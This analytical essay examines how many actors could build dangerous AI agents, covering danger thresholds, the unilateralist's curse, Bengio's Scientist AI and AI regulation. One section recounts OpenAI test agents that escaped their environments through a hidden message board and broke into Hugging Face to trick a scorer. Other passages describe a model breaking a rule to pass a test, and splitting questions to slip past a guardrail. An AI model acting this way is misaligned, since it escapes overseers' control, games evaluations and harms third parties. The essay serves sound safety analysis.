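$$W = \frac{L - (s_O - s_T)}{1 - r}.$$

With $r = 0$, the level is fixed and the period in the example stays at four months. With $r = 0.5$ it lasts eight months, and with $r = 0.75$ it lasts sixteen.

When $r$ reaches 1, the level is fully relative and time drops out of the outsiders' condition, which becomes

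$$s_O - L \ge D_0.$$

If the threshold is relative and outsiders' scaffolds don't make up enough of the lag, their agents never become dangerous, however capable they get, and only the trainers can build dangerous ones. If the threshold is fixed, outsiders eventually reach it, and the lag only determines when.

Toner has heard people argue on these grounds that only the frontier matters. She thinks better defensive models can help somewhat in some cases, but that society needs other defences too. Pilz and colleagues see two limits to defending with a better model. First, some fields may favour the attacker. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Second, if models approach a ceiling on some task, the leaders' advantage on that task shrinks until it is too small to help much with defence.

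Defenders also have to be allowed to use the better model. When Hugging Face's security team investigated the July 2026 break-in, the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked its requests. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) explains that these safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The team instead analysed more than 17,000 records of the break-in with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

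ORF Middle East, a think tank, uses the case to argue for building cyber defence on open models. It notes that Hugging Face had not been in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and that organisations in much of the developing world have almost no way to join such programmes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that open access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more where they have a strong natural advantage.

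Defenders who have only the same open-weight models as criminals get no advantage from the lag, so outsiders' agents can be dangerous to them even if the danger level is relative. The same agent may be harmless to a member of Glasswing but dangerous to an unvetted hospital.

Defenders as a whole don't seem to have kept up in 2026. Google's analysts counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. A single month is weak evidence, and the increase can't be due to GLM-5.3, since its weights came out only at the end of August.

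### Three harms

The danger level for breaking into a computer network depends on the network. A neglected office server doesn't get harder to attack when the frontier advances, and freely available models can already break into weakly defended networks, so for these targets the scaffolding threshold sets the number of actors. For a large bank with access to the best closed models, the danger level is closer to relative. The tests of long attacks suggest that open-weight models were still below that level in late 2026, while the best closed models may have been above it. The telecommunications provider in Malbear's account fell between these two cases, and outsiders' agents could apparently attack parts of its network.

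For a biological weapon, the danger level is mostly fixed, because a known pathogen doesn't become harder to make as models improve. The main question is probably whether a freely available model gives good enough answers, with or without a scaffold, and public evidence doesn't settle it. In 2025, developers couldn't rule out that some of their closed models could give dangerous help, and by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 matched one of that year's leading closed models in general ability. If biological ability followed the same pattern, both closed and freely available models might already exceed the danger level, but nobody has shown that they do. If they do, materials and laboratory work might limit the number of actors more than either training or scaffolding.

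Escape from human control involves several capabilities that models may reach at different times. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models can already break into simple targets and copy themselves there, and that frontier models succeed substantially more often. Outsiders can therefore build an agent that spreads to badly protected machines. Every model may still fall short of the fuller standard set by Kinniment and colleagues, which also requires an agent to support itself financially. The capability needed also depends partly on how effectively people would find the copies and shut them down.

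Toner excludes loss of control from her argument for adaptation. People have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Those who could and those who would

Almost no one who could build a dangerous agent wants to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should study the attributes of likely attackers before publishing weights, because capability tests alone don't cover those attributes.

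If $N$ actors could cause a harm and a fraction $q$ of them would, $qN$ actors are able and willing. For theft and espionage, $q$ may be fairly high among people with the right skills, since both can be profitable. Google's analysts found financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with attack agents. If one in 1,000 of the 10,000 capable operators were willing, there would be 10 attackers.

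Far fewer people want to kill strangers on a large scale. Suppose the fraction is one in a million. In a pool of 10,000 people, the expected number is 0.01, so there is probably nobody. In a pool of ten million, it is 10. The size of the pool therefore matters most for the rarest and worst motives. When the concern is mass murder, a release is much more worrying if it lets beginners do what only experts could do before than if only experts can use it.

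All these fractions are invented, and ability and willingness aren't independent. Someone with a strong motive can learn the skills or recruit a partner, and many experts have well-paid jobs to lose. Other people's mistakes matter too, and the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* studies how specific ones by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first AI-enabled terrorist attack.

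An agent can also cause harm that nobody wanted.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when the company was training research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI had cut many of the training tasks off from the internet and from each other. The agents discovered they could leave files for one another in an internal service for installing software, and they used the service as a message board. They also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

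A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. When the service broke down on 4 July, the people who handled the problem didn't know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and restarted the tests.

One of those tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to several groups of them.

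Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Forlini (2026) summarises their main findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most had already found a way to get the answers to their tasks by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

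OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check that worried the agents, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical".

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

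Having few actors does not guarantee safety. The agent mainly responsible for the break-in ran on an internal model that no outsider could use, and OpenAI is one of about five frontier developers. The break-in happened even though the number of actors was about as small as it can be and OpenAI did not want to cause it.

One reason is that a single actor can run a great many agents. Suppose each willing attacker causes one incident, and let $R$ be the number of agent runs and $a$ the chance that a run causes serious harm unprompted. The expected number of incidents is then

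$$qN + aR.$$

With five trainers, $qN$ may be practically zero. But if they did ten million runs and one in a million went badly wrong, they would still cause 10 incidents, the same as the number of willing attackers in the earlier example. These numbers are also made up. And 700 agents that cooperate in one attack shouldn't be counted as 700 independent accidents.

The chance $a$ also depends on the scaffold. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions. OpenAI had also not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimated that the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's test set-up was therefore riskier than its public product, even though both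 could use the same model.

Trainers also have a model before outsiders know it exists. Vetted defenders had months to prepare for open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview, but Hugging Face had no warning that a model like OpenAI's was running.

The small number of actors did help afterwards. Once OpenAI had identified its agents as the source, it stopped the tests, locked away the model's weights and delayed other training. Nobody could have done that for an open-weight model running on thousands of rented servers.

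Accidents could also become more common when the danger level falls below the capability of freely available models. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon, and those models don't always follow instructions either. Pogorelec reports that in one test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to get the right answer. Copying code is harmless by comparison, but it is also a case of a model breaking a rule to pass a test. Thousands of operators with such a model would add to both $N$ and $R$, and few of them would have OpenAI's monitoring or staff.

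## Whose restraint counts under each threshold

Even when every actor means well, a harmful step becomes more likely as more actors can take it, because one mistaken actor is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

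### One mistake is enough

If each of $n$ actors independently takes the step with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is about 5% for five actors, 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand.

Bostrom and colleagues derive $p$ from errors of judgement. Let $V$ be the true value of the step to everyone, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is $V$ plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the step is harmful, with $V = -1$. A single actor goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and the average of the estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the step is taken whenever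 the most optimistic actor's estimate is above zero.

Actors can correct for this by comparing their estimates. If they can't, each should suppose its estimate is the highest and ask whether the step would still be worthwhile. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, while each of two actors should require 0.54 and each of four should require 1. To apply this rule, an actor has to know roughly how many others face the same choice. A frontier developer can name its rivals, but someone deciding whether to build an agent on a downloaded model doesn't know who else is deciding.

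*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The formula also applies to good ideas, which are likelier to be carried out when more people are able to do so. The number of capable actors is therefore a reason for restraint only when the action does more harm than good. That is doubtful for many open-weight releases, since defenders such as Hugging Face's security team use the models too.

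### What the independence assumption hides

Real developers read the same research, run similar tests and watch each other. If a thousand of them relied on the same safety test, they would all go ahead or all hold back. If that test had a 1% chance of being misleading, the chance of a mistake would be 1%, however many developers relied on it.

One actor's choice also affects the next actor's. A developer that sees a rival publish a strong model may publish its own to keep its customers. The second release probably does less harm than the first, since anyone who wanted such a model already has one, but it also makes it easier for a third developer to decide to publish.

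Actors also differ in how likely they are to do something dangerous. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of publishing a dangerous model and a tenth has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50%. It stays at about 50% if one of the cautious nine shuts down, but falls to 0.9% if the tenth permanently decides not to publish. Restraint by an actor who was unlikely to publish anyway reduces the risk very little, so the most safety-minded developer can do little to solve the problem through its own good behaviour.

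### Training, release and building

People can hold back at three points on the way to a dangerous agent. A developer can decline to train the model. A developer that has trained it can decline to publish the weights or sell access. Someone with access to the model can decline to build the agent.

When only frontier developers have a model above the danger level, their decisions largely determine whether anyone builds a dangerous agent. If five developers each have a 1% chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one developer abstains. An agreement among all five would reduce the risk far more, and five companies are few enough to negotiate together.

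When a freely available model is above the danger level, restraint by builders achieves almost nothing. The earlier estimate was that 10,000 people could run a long, difficult attack. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, somebody almost certainly will. Even if nine in ten of them gave up agents forever, the chance of an attack would still be 63%.

In that case, the decisive choice is often whether to release a model's weights. Perhaps a dozen developers could publish a model near the frontier, and the first to publish one above the danger level decides for everyone else. Releasing weights is irreversible, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible steps.

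But a developer that withholds its model can't stop another from publishing a similar one, as Z.ai did less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* had argued that advances in open-weight models made the debate over withholding Mythos pointless. The newsletter was commenting on a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). It took the warning to mean that nobody could still reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users.

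"Moot" goes too far, because the delay gave vetted defenders time to find and fix flaws.

In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says that the most urgent place to intervene is the computing power that companies use to train the next generation of models, partly because "the models can be leaked" and "the methods can be copied". If a developer trains a dangerous model and decides never to release it, keeping it contained still depends partly on the developer's security staff and on anyone who might get past them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

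However, if someone else publishes an equally capable model, a developer that chooses not to train one does no more to keep dangerous agents out of circulation than if it had trained the model and not released it.

### The Scientist AI proposal

A developer could also train a very capable model designed not to act. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in 2025. They describe three pillars of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning), and intelligence. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and almost no affordances.

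Scientist AI consists of a world model, which produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. If someone asked how likely a software update was to break a hospital's booking system, Scientist AI would return a probability, and its training would not have favoured either outcome.

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers. A published election forecast can change the election, and if several forecasts would each come true once published, the system in effect gets to choose between them. The 2025 paper proposes several ways to keep agency from emerging like this:

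- Train the system on a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer.
- Make sure each question has only one correct probability, and reject questions that contradict themselves, since any answer to those could count as correct.
- Ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees the answer.
- Start afresh with every question, so that the system can't carry a plan from one to the next.
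- Favour simple theories. If a hidden goal takes ten extra bits to describe, a theory that contains it starts out $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times less probable.

These measures address unintended agency. They are much weaker against a person who deliberately turns the system into an agent with the kind of loop Bengio and colleagues describe.

### A predictor in someone else's loop

Suppose the builder wants to bring about an outcome $G$, such as access to a company's files. At each step, ordinary code or a small language model suggests a set $A$ of possible actions. The loop asks the predictor how likely $G$ would be after each one, given the history $x$ so far, and carries out the action with the highest score:

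$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \Pr(G \mid x, a).$$

It then adds the result to the history and asks again. With 50 suggestions at each of 200 steps, the job takes 10,000 questions.

A system that starts afresh with each question can still be built into an agent, because the loop resends the history, as a coding agent's scaffold does. Leaving the system's own situation out of the questions doesn't prevent this either, because the builder writes the questions and can include it.

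Such an agent might not be very capable. GPT-4 did poorly in METR's agent tests before post-training, so a model not trained to act can be a poor agent even if it knows a lot. The comparison is loose, though, because the predictor in this loop only judges actions. If it could foresee the results of actions better than any human expert, it would make even a mediocre planner dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail against deliberate conversion. It would estimate how likely a question or answer is to lead to harm, and withhold the answer if that probability were too high. The guardrail would need to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and it could use extra computation on questions that look like attacks. They also call for legislation, international treaties and tight security around the system, and say that technical measures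 won't be enough.

If the weights leaked, a thief could run the model without the guardrail, which is a separate check on its answers. The thief would then have a system that gives honest answers about weapons as well as about booking systems. A leaked Scientist AI could still be safer than a leaked frontier model in one way, because if the design worked it would have no goals of its own and would serve only the thief's. But the 2025 paper warns that asking the system for plans of action could bring back instrumental goals, meaning aims such as gaining power that help with almost any other aim.

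An outsider who could only buy answers would face the guardrail at every question. But they could divide a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. The guardrail in LawZero's later design compares the odds of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds would rise by a set amount or more. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and an attacker gets 200 answers that each stay just below it. If the effects add up, the logarithm rises by about 10, which multiplies the odds by

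$$e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

The chance of a one-in-a-million harm would then rise to about 2%. A limit on the total would prevent this, provided the operator could tell that all 200 questions came from the same person.

### What LawZero has said since

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, in June 2025. In January 2026 he said that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, according to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). LawZero had recruited people with experience in human rights and democratic values to its leadership partly for that reason.

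The most detailed later statement comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They consider all the predictors that training might produce and sort them into bands with about the same training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and $C$ the most that training can multiply that share. Then

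$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R.$$

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make that share up to a thousand times larger, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Both numbers in that example are invented, and the paper concedes that nobody can compute the real ones directly. It argues that $R$ should be small because a major disaster would take many coordinated wrong answers, and $C$ because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. The proof is only a few lines long, so the case depends on those two arguments. The paper also sets out requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished method.

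More importantly for counting actors, the result covers only danger that arises inside the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse by people or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. According to the abstract, the guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in an agent.

LawZero expects people to build agents around its predictor, under supervision. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate code, open to inspection, would handle actions such as searching or using tools. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts what the patch would do, and another layer of software compares the forecast with safety limits before allowing the installation. This is sensible for an honest operator, who can read the goal in the code. But it puts both the goal and the safety check in the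 scaffold, which is the part an outsider can replace most easily.

### "Others will build agents anyway"

Bengio and colleagues accept this objection in the 2025 paper and give three replies. First, Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for other developers' agents by estimating the harm from each proposed action and blocking the worst. Second, countries may agree more easily to restrict dangerous agents if they can get most of the benefits of AI without them. Third, humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, and Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a safe one is possible.

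The guardrail would help most with careless rather than hostile developers. OpenAI did not want to attack Hugging Face, and a good guardrail on its tests might have stopped the agents. A criminal running GLM-5.3 on a rented server wouldn't install a guardrail. The paper's only answer to that case is its reply about a defensive agent, which includes the concession that a world with non-agentic AI may still need agents.

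Building the guardrail also costs far more than turning the finished predictor into an agent, because it requires meeting the training threshold rather than only the scaffolding threshold. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that the guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agents it watched, and that LawZero aimed to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to train it at frontier scale (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). LawZero had $30 million, less than 3% of the estimated cost of a run the size of Grok 4.

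Bengio has since told CBS News that the rapid progress of 2026 led LawZero to aim for results that could matter sooner, such as showing that a different kind of training doesn't produce systems that cheat and hide it.

Non-agentic design could still make accidents much rarer among the developers who train the most capable models, and at first only they have those models. But it doesn't limit what others can do with a predictor, so releasing the predictor's weights would call for as much caution as releasing those of an equally capable agentic model.

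### What the rules reach

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The company that puts such a model on the EU market has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its other duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk. It therefore binds trainers when they release a model in Europe, even if they publish the weights.

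Someone who modifies another company's model can become responsible for the result. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which buys roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP at the rates used earlier, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Writing a scaffold involves no training, so someone who builds an agent this way never comes near the threshold. The Act has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but they aren't designed to cover criminals who use hacking agents.

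California's frontier law, passed in 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish certain information when they deploy a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold, and both laws mainly bind developers that train models.

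A fixed computing threshold also becomes easier to avoid as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today would take $10^{25}$ in about 15 months. A later developer could then train an equally dangerous model using a tenth of California's limit. That developer could give the model away without being covered by the rules that applied to the first company to reach the capability.

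In the United States, the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models. The Next Web reports that it doesn't cover open-source models so far. The framework concentrates on models that a developer can still withdraw.

| Rule | Trainers | Releasers | Builders of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, $10^{25}$ FLOP presumption | Bound if they put the model on the EU market | Bound, with open or closed weights | Only if they also retrain the model on a very large scale |
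| California and New York frontier laws | Bound above $10^{26}$ operations | Bound if they also trained the model | Not covered |
| White House voluntary framework | No legal duty | Reviews of some closed models; reportedly none of open ones | Not covered |

Builders are subject to ordinary criminal law, since breaking into someone else's computer is illegal almost everywhere. But the police mostly enforce that law after the harm is done, and only against people they can find and arrest.

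The developers whose release decisions matter most in late 2026 are largely Chinese, and pressure on American companies won't affect them directly. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has endorsed open weights while stressing human control over AI. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who finds that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Its two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights suggests that it exercises some restraint of its own, although the model's safeguards were still weak.
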